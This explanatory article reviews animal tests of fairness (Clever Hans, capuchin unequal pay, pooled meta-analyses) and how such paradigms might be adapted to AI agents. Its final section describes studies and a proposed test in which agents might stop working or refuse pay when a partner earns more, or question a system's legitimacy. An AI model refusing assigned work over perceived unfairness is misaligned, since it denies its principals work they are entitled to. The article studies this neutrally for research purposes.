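# Animal-behaviour tests of fairness and helping, applied to AI agents

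## Comparative cognition and why its tests are tried on AI

Comparative cognition is the study of mental capacities across species through controlled behavioural experiments. A typical question is whether a scrub jay, a bird that hides food in many places, remembers what it hid, where, and how long ago. The jay cannot report what it remembers, so researchers have to infer it from the jay's behaviour in a set-up they designed. They let it hide worms, which rot, and watch whether it still searches for them after they have had time to go bad. A standard set-up that other laboratories can repeat with other subjects is called a paradigm.

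Some of the best-known experiments in comparative cognition test whether an animal minds getting less than its neighbour, as in a study of capuchin monkeys, or whether it will help another animal out of trouble. Researchers have recently begun to run related tests on AI systems, mostly large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

A language model has learned from an enormous amount of human writing about fairness, so when asked what it thinks on the subject, it can answer fluently whatever drives its choices. This leaves researchers in roughly the same position as animal psychologists, who study subjects very unlike humans and whose observations could have several explanations. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methods in Comparative Cognition*, one of the major challenges in comparative cognition is that very different mental processes can produce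 exactly the same behaviour.

### Clever Hans and Morgan's Canon

The standard cautionary example is Hans, a horse that became famous in the early 1900s for answering questions by tapping his hoof. Hans, who belonged to a German named Wilhelm von Osten, seemed to add, read and tell the time. Some people suspected a trick, but as the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell recounts in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, Hans could perform with his owner absent, and a 1904 inquiry concluded that his abilities were genuine.

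The psychologist Oskar Pfungst settled the matter with tests, reported in *Clever Hans*, that varied only whether the questioner knew the answer. When the questioner knew the number on a card, Hans tapped it correctly in 98% of 42 trials. When nobody present could see the card, he was correct in 8% of 49 trials. For sums, von Osten and Pfungst each whispered one number into the horse's ear, so that only Hans could know the total. Hans got 3 out of 31 sums right this way, and 29 out of 31 when they repeated the sums knowing the total.

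Pfungst then fitted Hans with large blinders. Hans was right in 89% of the trials in which he could see the questioner and in 6% of those in which he could not. He was responding to the questioner's head movements. Without realizing it, people bent slightly forward after asking a question, which started the tapping, and jerked their heads slightly upward when the count reached the right number, which stopped it.

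In an earlier round of trials, Hans wore smaller blinders and strained to see around them. In 39 of the 108 trials, Pfungst could not tell whether Hans had succeeded, and Hans answered 72% of those 39 correctly. Von Osten counted such trials as ones in which the horse could not see, so the inadequate blinders made it seem, wrongly, that Hans needed no visual signal.

Animal psychologists have a rule called Morgan's Canon, after the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan, that an action should not be explained by a higher mental faculty if a lower one can explain it. On one reading, Morgan's own reason was that higher faculties evolved from lower ones and so should be rarer in nature. Many philosophers now reject the canon as a general rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports their complaints that nobody can say clearly which faculties count as higher, and that different kinds of simplicity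 often favour different explanations.

That reason is hard to apply to a language model, which has no such ancestry. It is also unclear whether reproducing a pattern from millions of human texts is a "lower" process than working out who has received less. Pfungst's method still applies, because researchers can name the rival explanation and then change the one circumstance that would show whether it is right.

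### What kind of subject a language model is

Developers train a language model in stages. First, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of text in a vast collection, and an algorithm adjusts its internal connections to improve the predictions. The model can then plausibly continue almost any text, including a story about two people dividing a cake. In the next stage, called post-training, developers shape the model into an assistant, often by rewarding preferred answers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power at the time of use.

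A language-model agent is a language model that acts over several steps in an environment or a game. It receives a description of the situation, chooses an action, receives the result and chooses again. The Report describes AI agents more broadly, as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight.

Both stages of training can produce fair-looking choices, since the text contains many examples of people being fair and the rewards may favour answers that sound fair. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), a proposal to extend comparative psychology to machines, also points out that safety tuning, system instructions, tools and added memory can substantially change how an artificial agent appears to think. A monkey's character stays more or less the same from day to day, but adding a paragraph to a model's instructions may in effect give the experimenter a different subject. A result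 therefore applies to the model together with its instructions and tools.

### Crediting too much and crediting too little

Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, see two motives in existing work that runs psychological tests on AI. Some researchers want to know what AI can and cannot do, to improve it and use it safely. Others think AI may be a new class of cognitive system, worth studying for its own sake and for what it reveals about human minds.

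In *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems*, the published version of their argument, the three psychologists warn against two opposite mistakes. One is under-attribution, or denying a capacity that the subject has. For example, early studies concluded that dogs cannot keep track of a hidden object. The experimenter hid a reward in a container, moved the container out of sight, left the reward there and then showed the dog the empty container. Dogs did badly on this task, but later work found that the container distracted them, and other tasks now suggest that dogs can track hidden objects.

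Their example from AI is arithmetic. Language models process text in chunks called tokens, and a common number such as 100 may be a single chunk, which makes long sums awkward. When researchers made a model split numbers from right to left instead, its results improved greatly, so the weakness lay largely in how the numbers were presented.

Over-attribution is the mistake people made with Hans, and they could repeat it by assuming that image-recognition programs see as humans do. These programs can match or beat humans at naming objects in photographs, but changes too small for a person to notice can make their accuracy collapse. Voudouris and colleagues take this as a sign that the programs rely mostly on surface features such as texture.

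In *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024), the philosophers Millière and Rathkopf say they think researchers have worried a lot about crediting language models with abilities they lack, but hardly at all about missing abilities they have. They write that a model can pass a test without using the ability being tested, and can also fail for reasons unrelated to that ability. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same point by distinguishing competence, the underlying capacity, from performance, which is what the subject does on a given occasion. For example, a model that has had no post-training may fail a test because it cannot reply in the required format, even though it assigns the highest probability to the right answer.

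Fairness tests can lead to both mistakes. A model might split a sum evenly because stories about sharing usually end that way, and an observer might credit it with a concern for equality. Or the model might decline to play, replying that an AI has no use for money, and an observer might conclude that inequality makes no difference to its choices.

### Five principles from animal research

In *Position*, Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025) drew five principles for testing language models from the experience of animal researchers. None is unusual, but AI researchers have often skipped them.

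**Experimenters should design controls that try to break their favoured explanation.** In one early study, chimpanzees learned to pick the picture that matched a sample and were right more than 90% of the time. Further controls showed that they had memorised 17 separate combinations rather than learned a general rule of matching. Mitchell gives an example that involves helping. A 2007 study found that babies preferred a puppet that helped another puppet up a hill to one that pushed it down. In 2012 a second team noticed that the climbing puppet bounced at the top only in the helping scenes. When they moved the bounce to the pushing scenes, the babies preferred the pusher. The original team objected to details of the second study. In 2024, seventeen years after the original study, a replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

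Tests should use varied materials. Researchers testing whether macaques can judge the number of items in a picture needed seven sets of pictures, because the monkeys could otherwise have gone by the total dark area or the size of the dots. The amount of material can also matter. Pigeons that had 24 pictures to match memorised them, while pigeons with several hundred switched to a rule. A fairness test should therefore change the sums, names, objects and story, and check that the choice stays the same.

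Studying the pattern of errors behind a score reveals more than the score alone. *Position* asks in which situations a model reasons logically, and what those situations have in common, instead of asking whether it can.

It helps to describe behaviour separately from the mechanism that produces it, and animal researchers use the label "functional" to do this. For example, adult meerkats injure prey before giving it to very young pups, and do so less as the pups grow. This looks like teaching, but most definitions require a teacher to have some idea of what the pupil knows, and there may be no evidence either way about whether the meerkats do. Researchers can still call the behaviour "functional" teaching because it meets the outward criteria. In the same way, an agent that reliably divides rewards equally is functionally fair, whether it has something like a preference for equality or has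 picked up a habit from its training text.

**A test should suit its subject.** An animal may fail a test because it is frightened, bored or unable to see the stimulus. A language model has no body and no direct experience of the physical world, so a test built around physical skill may hide its abilities in other areas.

Rane and colleagues tried the principles on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The task was transitive inference, such as working out that A is bigger than C from the facts that A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. The model got 97% right with animal names in their true order of size, 92% with random strings of letters, and 78% with the animals in reverse order, so knowledge about real animals probably affected its answers. The researchers then removed the word "bigger". The model saw two words at a time, chose one and learned only whether its choice was correct, much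 as a pigeon would. It mastered the neighbouring pairs within three to five trials, but scored 40% on new pairs, where guessing would give 50%.

GPT-4o is far behind current models, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest. The last result is also open to objection under the fifth principle, because a text-trained system may do badly in a pigeon task for reasons that have little to do with logic. Still, someone who ran only the first version would have formed a very different view of the model.

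Some researchers argue that comparing language models with any animal is pointless because the models use so much data and computing power and depend so heavily on language. Rane and colleagues answer that animal researchers already study extremely diverse forms of intelligence and have found methods that work across them, though they admit that these methods may reveal less about language models than they hope. Others have already run such tests on language models. *CheeseBench* (2026), for instance, uses tests from rodent research and gives the models only a numerical reward as feedback.

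The reply seems right about methods, since a control for a hidden cue is useful whether the subject is an animal or an AI. It applies less well to interpreting results. When a chimpanzee reacts to unequal treatment as a human would, common descent gives some reason to suspect a similar cause. A language model resembles humans because it learned from their writing, and that resemblance could be quite shallow.

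### Fairness, helping and altruism

People use the terms "fairness" and "prosocial behaviour" loosely in this area. Fairness concerns how outcomes or treatment compare between individuals. Prosocial behaviour benefits another individual, whatever its motive. A concern for fairness can lead to behaviour that isn't prosocial, since someone who rejects an unfair deal may leave everybody poorer.

Kopp, Kanngiesser and colleagues (2024), in *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour*, use a stricter definition of prosocial behaviour to compare children and other primates. The act must benefit another, and the actor must intend that benefit and not be forced. Fruit that slips from an ape's hand and feeds the animal below does not count. The definition leaves the motive open, so the actor may care about the other, want a reward or expect a favour in return. Punishing a wrongdoer on behalf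 of the group can also count. Intention is the hard condition to apply to AI, so the label "functional" is useful again here.

Altruism has the least settled meaning of the three terms, and Kopp and colleagues avoid it. Psychologists usually mean help motivated by concern for another's welfare. Behavioural economists require the helper to give something up. Biologists mean help that reduces the helper's chances of survival or reproduction, regardless of motive, and neither has a clear equivalent for a language model.

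### A formula for disliking inequality

Inequity aversion, a negative response to unequal outcomes, has a standard mathematical form. The economists Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), proposed it to explain why people behave selfishly in some experiments and fairly in others. For two players it reads:

U = own payoff − α × (shortfall behind the other) − β × (lead over the other)

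U is how much the player values the outcome. The shortfall is zero for a player who is not behind, and the lead is zero for one who is not ahead, so at most one of the two penalties applies. α measures disadvantageous inequity aversion, the dislike of having less than a partner, and β measures advantageous inequity aversion, the dislike of having more. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α, because people mind being behind at least as much as being ahead. They also keep β between 0 and 1. At β = 0.5, a player who is ahead is indifferent between keeping a dollar and giving it to the partner. At β = 1, the player would be willing to throw a dollar away to reduce the lead. Fehr and Schmidt find this very implausible.

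In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum and the other accepts or rejects the proposal. If the responder rejects it, both get nothing. An offer of 2 out of 10 would leave the responder 6 behind the proposer. If the responder's weight on being behind is α = 0.5, the offer is worth 2 − 0.5 × 6 = −1. Rejection is worth 0, so the responder rejects the offer. An offer of 3 is worth 3 − 0.5 × 4 = 1, so the responder accepts it. The break-even share is α/(1 + 2α) of the total, which here is a quarter, or 2.5 out of 10. A purely selfish responder, with α = 0, would accept any positive amount.

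The formula includes only outcomes. Fehr and Schmidt acknowledge that intentions also matter, but left them out to keep the equation manageable. A value of α also doesn't explain why an agent made its choices, since an indignant person and a program trained on many accounts of people rejecting low offers could both have an α of 0.5.

Under the formula, refusing makes sense in the ultimatum game because it also leaves the other player with nothing. If the other player keeps the 8 whatever happens, accepting 2 is still worth −1, but refusing is now worth 0 − 0.5 × 8 = −4. A player who follows the formula should therefore take the poor reward, however unfair it is. The formula cannot explain why an animal would refuse it.

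## Unequal pay for capuchin monkeys

In *Monkeys reject unequal pay* (2003), the primatologists Sarah Brosnan and Frans de Waal described brown capuchin monkeys that turned down food they normally accept after seeing another monkey get something better. The study became one of the most famous in animal behaviour, partly because of a video of a monkey throwing cucumber at the experimenter. Researchers still disagree about what the monkeys were objecting to.

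### Stones, cucumber and grapes

The experiment used token exchange, a task in which the subject hands over an object in return for a reward. Brosnan gave a monkey a token, a small granite stone, then held out her open hand and waited up to 60 seconds for the monkey to return it. If it did, she took a piece of food from a transparent bowl and gave it to the monkey. The monkeys had at least two years' experience of this trade and normally completed at least 95% of exchanges.

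The food was either a quarter of a cucumber slice or a grape. Every monkey chose the grape over the cucumber at least 90% of the time, but they all readily traded stones for cucumber when nothing better was available.

Two monkeys sat next to each other with a mesh partition between them, so that each could see what the other did and got. They took turns, 25 each per session, and the partner went first. The subject, whose behaviour Brosnan and de Waal were measuring, only ever received cucumber. What changed was the partner's side of the chamber:

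| Condition | What happened on the partner's side | Subject's refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Equal pay | The partner traded a stone for cucumber | 5% |
| Unequal pay | The partner traded a stone for a grape | 40% |
| Partner paid without working | The partner got a grape for nothing | 80% |
| Empty cage | There was no partner, and Brosnan put a grape where the partner usually sat | 45% |

These percentages follow from the rates of completed exchanges in *Yerkes study* (Duncan, 2003), a news report for Emory University, where Brosnan and de Waal worked.

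In a little under half of the refusals, the monkey did not return the stone. In the rest, she returned it but would not take or eat the cucumber. Some monkeys threw the stone or the food out of the chamber.

The sample was tiny, with only five monkeys, all female, going through all four conditions. Brosnan and de Waal had also started with five males, but in preliminary tests the males traded just as readily whatever their partner got. The finding still made an immediate impression. In Science News' *Unfair Trade*, Ernst Fehr, one of the two economists behind the inequity-aversion formula, called it a "very important finding" and said that inequity aversion must have very deep evolutionary roots.

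### What each condition rules out

In the baseline condition, the monkeys received equal pay and almost always traded, so they cannot have been tired of the task, put off by cucumber or distracted by having a neighbour.

The condition in which the partner got a grape without working tests whether effort matters. The food was the same as under unequal pay, yet refusals doubled, so food quality alone cannot explain them. Brosnan and de Waal took this as a sign that monkeys compare effort as well as rewards. Alternatively, a monkey that sees grapes given for free may have less reason to think handing over stones is worthwhile.

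The most important condition is the empty cage, which tests the disappointment hypothesis that animals refuse a poor reward because they can see a better one, whether or not another animal gets it. If the monkeys minded only that a neighbour was doing better, they should have traded normally when there was no neighbour. Instead they refused 45% of the time, slightly more often than when a partner was earning grapes. On these totals, disappointment alone could explain the unequal-pay result.

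Brosnan and de Waal answered that refusals became rarer during a session when the grapes went into an empty cage, but more common when a partner ate them. In a 2004 reply to critics, they compared these trends directly and found a clear statistical difference. The grapes were left to pile up in the empty cage because removing them would have disturbed the monkeys. This helps their case, since a growing pile of unreachable grapes should make disappointment worse, yet the monkeys refused less often. But the evidence came from five animals, and a monkey on her own may calm down for reasons unrelated to fairness.

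### Refusing makes the gap wider

Fehr and Schmidt's formula cannot explain why monkeys refused cucumber when a partner got a grape. A monkey that refused ended up with nothing while her partner kept the grape, so refusing increased the inequality, unlike rejecting an offer in the ultimatum game.

Brosnan and de Waal replied that the monkeys had no way to change the division. The researchers had wanted to know whether monkeys would notice unequal treatment and react to it, which they regard as an evolutionary precursor of the human response. The reply is reasonable, but it means giving up the definition they had borrowed from Fehr and Schmidt, under which people sacrifice some of their own payoff to make outcomes more equal, because the monkeys' sacrifice made outcomes less equal.

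Oberliessen and Kalenscher (2019), in *Social and Non-social Mechanisms of Inequity Aversion in Non-human Animals*, compare the monkeys' task to the impunity game, in which one player offers another a share of some money and keeps the rest even if the offer is rejected. People often turn down unfair offers in this game too, although refusing costs them money and doesn't affect the proposer. Oberliessen and Kalenscher attribute this to an emotional response to unfairness.

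A refusal can therefore be a protest even when it achieves nothing. The difficulty with monkeys is finding out what they are protesting about.

Some experiments avoid the problem by letting the animal choose between an equal and an unequal division. These fit the formula better because the animal's choice affects the inequality. In Oberliessen and Kalenscher's review, rats and some capuchins avoided divisions that gave them less than their partner, but chimpanzees and dogs did not.

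### Four explanations for a refusal

If a capuchin drops her cucumber after seeing her neighbour get a grape, she may be making a social comparison. She may mind getting less than another monkey for the same work, which is called inequity aversion.

The monkey may also be disappointed because seeing a grape has made the cucumber less appealing. In that case, she would feel the same if the grape had gone into an empty cage.

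The monkey could instead be disappointed in the experimenter, who had grapes available but chose to give her cucumber. On this view, she is comparing how the experimenter treated her with how he or she could have treated her, without considering the other monkey.

Finally, she may be frustrated because she used to get grapes herself. Some of the monkeys in the 2003 experiment served as both partners and subjects, so a monkey could have earned grapes in one session and cucumber in a later one.

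Roma and colleagues tested the frustration explanation with eight capuchins. Oberliessen and Kalenscher report that monkeys that always received cucumber refused it no more often when their neighbour was getting grapes, but monkeys used to grapes refused cucumber more often than those that had only ever had cucumber. Brosnan and de Waal then reanalysed their own data. According to the review *Inequity aversion in dogs*, they found that subjects that had earlier received grapes as partners reacted no differently from those that had not. Roma's monkeys also got their food without working for it, and defenders of inequity aversion think that animals only object to unequal rewards when they have worked for them. Frustration of this kind clearly exists, but it probably doesn't explain the 2003 result.

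Disappointment about the food is harder to dismiss. The original paper states that grapes were visible in every condition except equal pay, so the equal and unequal pay conditions differed both in what the partner received and in whether grapes were visible. Oberliessen and Kalenscher repeat a later defence that the better food was equally visible in both conditions, but this contradicts the original paper's description.

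Later experiments with capuchins gave conflicting results. In one by Dubreuil and colleagues, the monkeys refused most often when good food piled up in view, and less often when a partner ate it (described in Titchener, Thiriau and colleagues, 2023, *Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour*). This fits disappointment better than envy, though these monkeys did not have to work either. Van Wolkenten, Brosnan and de Waal then repeated the original experiment with 13 capuchins and more controls, and again concluded that the monkeys disliked inequity.

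### When a machine hands out the food

In most of these experiments, a person decides who gets what. To test whether that matters, Engelmann, Clift and colleagues (2017) had a machine distribute the food to some of the nine chimpanzees they tested at Leipzig Zoo (*Social disappointment explains chimpanzees' behaviour in the inequity aversion task*).

When a chimpanzee pulled a tool out of an apparatus, one piece of food landed on a table and another disappeared into a trap. The chimpanzee could reach the food on the table by pushing the tool back in. The subject could see a good piece and a poor piece beforehand, and always got the poor one. A person moved the food for some chimpanzees, while for the others it fell automatically, while an experimenter pulled ropes out of sight. Every subject had some sessions next to a partner who got the good food and some next to an empty room.

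The explanations predict different results here. Social comparison should produce more refusals when a partner is present, whoever or whatever distributes the food. Disappointment about the food should produce the same number of refusals in every condition, since the good food is always visible. Disappointment with the experimenter should produce refusals mainly when a person distributes the food.

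The chimpanzees refused food in 26.1% of trials with a person and 2.4% of trials with the machine. With a person, they refused more often when the next room was empty than when it held a well-fed partner. Social comparison would produce the opposite pattern. Engelmann and colleagues suggest that watching another chimpanzee eat creates competition for food and makes it harder to refuse.

They also considered whether the chimpanzees were trying to change the person's behaviour, which would be pointless with a machine. They think this unlikely, because the chimpanzees hardly ever begged or protested. Most of those that refused kept the tool or dropped it, and went to sit in a corner.

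The experiment has three weaknesses. Different chimpanzees faced the person and the machine, and with only nine animals, a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference in results. There was no equal-pay condition. And if a neighbour's eating makes animals keener to take food, this competition effect could hide a dislike of unequal pay in the comparison with an empty room.

Titchener and colleagues ran a similar experiment with 12 long-tailed macaques, which pulled a lever to bring food towards them on a small conveyor belt. Seven monkeys dealt with a person and five with a machine. The typical (median) refusal rates in a session were:

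| Who distributed the food | Partner getting better food | No partner |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 16.7% | 25% |
| Machine | 0% | 4.2% |

The pattern is similar to the chimpanzees'. Titchener said in the German Primate Center's *The evolution of the sense of fairness* (2023) that monkeys have no social expectations of a vending machine.

But this experiment also included an equal-pay condition, and its result fits the disappointment explanation less well. When both monkeys got the poor food, refusals were very rare even with a person in charge. Good food was still on display, so the person could have given something better, and the monkeys should have been disappointed. Titchener and colleagues point out that the person never reached for the good food in this condition, so the monkeys may not have thought of it as available. They also admit that inequity aversion would predict this result.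 They ran the equal-pay sessions last, which makes the comparison less certain, and they conclude that more than one factor was at work.

Oberliessen and Kalenscher raise two objections to the idea that animals are disappointed with the experimenter. First, the explanation isn't particularly simple, since the animal has to realise that the person could have done better. Second, the animal might still feel unfairly treated and merely blame the person instead of the partner, which they think would be a form of inequity aversion.

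The second objection stretches the term "inequity aversion" too far. Inequity aversion is a response to unequal outcomes, so an animal that would react the same way with no other animal present isn't showing it. The animal may still have expectations about how others ought to treat it, which would be interesting for different reasons.

### Pooling 60,430 observations

Most of these studies tested only a few animals. Ritov, Völter and colleagues (2024), in *No evidence for inequity aversion in non-human animals*, therefore requested the raw data from 30 suitable publications and analysed 23 studies together. These covered 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species, including chimpanzees, capuchins, ravens and parrots. In every study, the animal performed a task and could then accept or refuse a poor reward. Twenty of the studies used token exchange.

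Ritov and colleagues labelled each observation by whether treatment was unequal and whether a better reward was prominently in view. Treatment was unequal if a partner was present and got better food, or got the same food for less work. A better reward was prominently in view if the experimenter handled one or a partner ate one. A grape given to a partner meets both criteria, while a grape placed in an empty cage counts only as a better reward in view.

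They then used logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes. In simplified form:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + β × C

Here p is the probability that the animal refuses, and p / (1 − p) is the odds of refusal. C is 1 when the condition applies and 0 when it doesn't, and a sets the refusal rate when C is 0. The condition multiplies the odds of refusal by e^β, where e is about 2.718, so a β of 0 means no change. The full models also let a and β vary between species, studies and individual animals, so the reported β is an average.

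| Question | Studies; animals | β (95% interval) | Odds multiplied by | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do animals refuse more when a partner gets better treatment? | 23; 302 | 0.257 (−0.029 to 0.543) | 1.29 | 0.09 |
| Do animals refuse more when a better reward is in view? | 23; 302 | 0.513 (0.108 to 0.955) | 1.67 | 0.034 |
| With a better reward in view anyway, does unequal treatment add anything? | 17; 244 | −0.001 (−0.392 to 0.347) | 1.00 | 0.99 |

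The p-value is the probability of getting an effect at least this large if the condition made no difference. By convention, researchers call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05.

For an animal that refuses 10% of the time, the coefficient in the first model means that unequal treatment would raise refusals to about 13%. The interval runs from just under 10% to 16%, so there may be no increase. In the second model, having a better reward in view would raise refusals from 10% to about 16%, with an interval from 11% to 22%. In the third, an animal that refuses 10% of the time when a better reward is merely in view would still refuse 10% of the time when a partner gets that reward.

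The third model is the most informative because it separates social comparison from disappointment. It includes only studies with a condition that disappointed the animals without treating them unequally. In many of these, the experimenter showed both animals a grape and then gave both cucumber. This is a better control than an empty cage because the subject still has company. The first model is harder to interpret because its comparison group combines these disappointing conditions with ordinary equal rewards.

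The interval in the third model runs from 7% to 14% in the same example, so inequality could still have a modest effect. Ritov and colleagues planned only the first model in advance and describe the other two as exploratory, which is a reason for some caution about the disappointment result.

They also analysed several groups of species separately, in case the other species were masking an effect in a few. Unequal treatment had no significant effect in any group. For chimpanzees the estimate was close to zero (β = −0.075). For capuchins it was positive but very uncertain (β = 0.375, interval −0.294 to 0.979), based on 43 monkeys in five studies. Even the top of that interval corresponds to odds only about 2.7 times higher. Sorting the four conditions of the 2003 experiment in the same way gives odds roughly 4.5 times higher, so the original effect was probably an overestimate.

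The disappointment result isn't secure for capuchins either. The estimated effect was large (β = 0.980) but not statistically significant (p = 0.17). The pooled data favour disappointment as an explanation across animals in general, but they don't settle what drives the behaviour of capuchins, the species that started the argument.

Ritov and colleagues note that when researchers ran equivalent procedures with people, a partner's better reward had an effect beyond disappointment. This suggests that the task can detect social comparison.

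### The remaining case for inequity aversion

Ritov and colleagues excluded all studies of dogs from their meta-analysis, though they acknowledge that these studies have often reported inequity aversion. They did so because dog studies generally count how many times a dog obeys a command before it gives up, which isn't comparable with accepting or refusing a reward.

*Inequity aversion in dogs* describes the best-known of these studies, in which pairs of dogs gave their paw to an experimenter in return for bread or sausage. They didn't mind getting bread while their partner got sausage. But when they got nothing, they stopped sooner if their partner got bread than if they were alone. Two further studies found the same pattern, but in another, pet dogs pressing a buzzer gave up just as early without a partner. So there is reasonable evidence that some dogs object to getting nothing when another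 dog gets something, which is a cruder response than the one Brosnan and de Waal described.

Ritov and colleagues also left out tasks in which two animals work together for the food. This is a more serious gap, because fairness is supposed to matter most when partners divide what they produced together. In *Exploring the Cognitive Capacities of Japanese Macaques in a Cooperation Game*, for example, macaques were more likely to show stress or aggression after cooperating for a smaller share than for an equal one. The researchers could not completely rule out that the monkeys had expected the larger reward because they could see it.

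Ritov and colleagues could not get the data from seven suitable studies, so these are missing from their analysis. The omission probably matters less because only one of the seven had reported inequity aversion.

Defenders also argue that the response depends on circumstances. Studies have linked it to sex, age, personality, how long the animals have lived together, and details such as whether they sit side by side. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing*, a 2025 study of capuchins, notes that experiments have consistently found that capuchins repay others who share food with them, while the results on inequity vary with apparently minor details of the experiment or the housing.

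Context effects are plausible, since people also treat friends and strangers differently. But with so many possible influences, researchers can explain away almost any negative result after the fact. Ritov and colleagues add that some of the proposed influences, such as hunger or a small difference between the foods, should also weaken disappointment, which did appear in their data. For a convincing defence, researchers would need to specify in advance the circumstances in which the effect should appear, and then find it in a large sample.

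Brosnan suggests that inequity aversion evolved because animals that cooperate with non-relatives risk being exploited. An animal that notices it is getting less can protest or find a better partner. This would explain why an animal might refuse a reward even when refusing widens the gap, since losing a meal today could lead to better treatment later. If so, inequity aversion should appear mainly in species that cooperate outside the family. Some early results were consistent with this, as orangutans and squirrel monkeys, which cooperate less, did not react to unequal rewards.

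The pooled data support the account less well. Ritov and colleagues separately analysed the species for which at least one study had reported inequity aversion, all of them cooperative, and found no significant effect (β = 0.200, p = 0.25). They also point out that the account was partly based on the same experiments, so its early agreement with them is weak evidence for it.

In their 2025 commentary *Fairness expectations scaffolded the evolution of larger groups*, Ritov, Jacobs and Engelmann propose instead that our ancestors first had expectations about how particular companions should treat them, and that these later developed into expectations of fairness. A chimpanzee that is disappointed with an experimenter would fit the earlier stage.

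The strongest new evidence on the other side comes from bonobos. In *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions*, Radovanović, Lorskens and colleagues (2025) repeated a 2009 token-exchange experiment and combined the old and new data, for a total of nine bonobos. The odds of a completed exchange were about three times higher when rewards were equal. Both kinds of food were visible in both conditions, so the mere sight of better food cannot explain the difference. However, the bonobos refused in only 57 of the 1,138 new trials, and the meta-analysis already included the older data.

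Radovanović and colleagues then repeated the person-and-machine experiment with six bonobos and got nearly the reverse of the chimpanzee result. The bonobos refused most often when a machine distributed the food and a partner got the better piece. Social comparison can explain that, but disappointment with a person can't. However, only three bonobos interacted with the machine, and the researchers had to repeat one of its two conditions after adjusting the apparatus. When a person distributed the food, a partner's better reward did not increase refusals, although it had done so in the token exchange. They say they have no plausible explanation for this, and suggest an experiment in which a person prepares the rewards and then leaves the room before the bonobo receives one.

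## An unequal-pay test for an AI agent

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct adaptation of the token-exchange test for AI agents. Such a test would give an agent paid work, show it a partner earning more for the same work, and count how often the agent then stopped working or refused its pay. It would also need a control condition in which the agent could see the better pay but no partner received it, since the dispute about capuchins centred on that control. A few existing experiments include some of these elements.

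### The nearest experiments

The closest study to an unequal-pay test for AI agents is *Does overwork make agents Marxist?*, from the newsletter Free Systems. The researchers ran 3,680 sessions with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. In each session, they told the agent that it was "Worker C" on a four-person team and had it summarise a technical document. The agent then learned how much the four workers had earned. Some agents heard that everyone had earned the same. Others heard that pay depended on performance, that a coin flip had decided it, or that a human-operated system had received more. The coin flip matters most here because it gives the agent no reason to think that the better-paid worker deserved more.

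Each agent then completed a survey of political attitudes. Pay made no big difference to the answers, but how a manager responded to the agents' work had more effect. The manager quickly accepted summaries from half the agents and sent the other agents' summaries back five or six times without explaining what was wrong. Agents whose work was sent back were more likely to question the legitimacy of the system, although their average answers moved by only about 2% to 5%.

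The experiment does not show whether an underpaid agent would refuse to work. The agents learned their pay only after finishing, when they could no longer refuse, and a survey measures only what a model writes about fairness. The experiment also varied how much revision an agent had to do, not how its workload compared with a colleague's.

*Functional Welfare for AI Safety* (2026) cites a study in which Gemma 3, a Google model, produced increasingly distressed text as a user kept rejecting its answers. Experimenters running an unequal-pay test should therefore accept the agent's work every time. Otherwise, they could mistake a reaction to rejection for a reaction to low pay.

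*neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) measured choices instead of attitudes. Eight models chose among four ways of giving points to themselves and to another model. In one version, a model could take 5 points while the other got 7, or take 4 while the other got 2. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 took the 4 every time, giving up a point to finish ahead.

Under Fehr and Schmidt's formula, the first option is worth 5 − 2α and the second 4 − 2β, so a player prefers the second if α is greater than 0.5 + β. A strong dislike of being behind would therefore explain the choice. So would a wish to win, which the instructions encouraged by describing a 100-point evaluation and later telling the models whether they were leading or lagging. Ramamoorthy and colleagues say that Claude and DeepSeek were maximising their advantage, but they call Mistral Small, which reliably chose the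 same option, consistently cooperative. The choice fits both descriptions. The experiment also had no equivalent of the empty cage, because another model was always in the game.

Other studies are less similar to the unequal-pay test. *Fair Like Us?* (2026) puts models in the position of someone with a stake in how resources are divided and compares their judgments with people's, but the models don't work for pay. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), agents respond when one player short-changes another, but nobody underpays the agents themselves.

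### What could serve as pay

What follows is an illustration of how a closer test could work. Nobody has run it, and its results are invented.

The hardest choice is the reward. Nobody has shown that anything works on a language model in the way food works on a monkey.

**Points** are the easiest to give. Numerical rewards change a model during training, but points an experimenter mentions in a prompt only add to the text the model is reading. The model may still try to collect them, perhaps because people in its training text usually want points.

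An experimenter could solve this by telling the agent to want its pay. The workers in *Law in Silico* (2025), a simulated society, are told to maximise their personal welfare, which includes higher wages, reasonable hours and cash, so a worker that objects to low pay is following its instructions. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, describes this as a difficult trade-off. A vague prompt may lead the model to do a different task from the one the researcher intended, while a very specific one may only measure how well the model follows instructions.

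**Stated money** has the same problem, and the amount may hardly matter. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) reports how GPT-4o played versions of the prisoner's dilemma, a game about whether to cooperate, when each point was worth $50 or $5,000. The three average rates describing its strategy were 95%, 96% and 8% at the lower stakes, and 95%, 97% and 4% at the higher ones. The model may have treated the dollar amounts as labels, or it might have played the same way for any amount. Either way, an experimenter could not assume that an agent prefers $10 to $2 as a monkey prefers a grape to a slice of cucumber.

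**A computing budget**, such as permission to write more while working on a later problem, would at least change what the agent could do. But it has value only if the agent is trying to solve that problem. An agent with a small budget might also stop because the budget had run out, which would look like a refusal.

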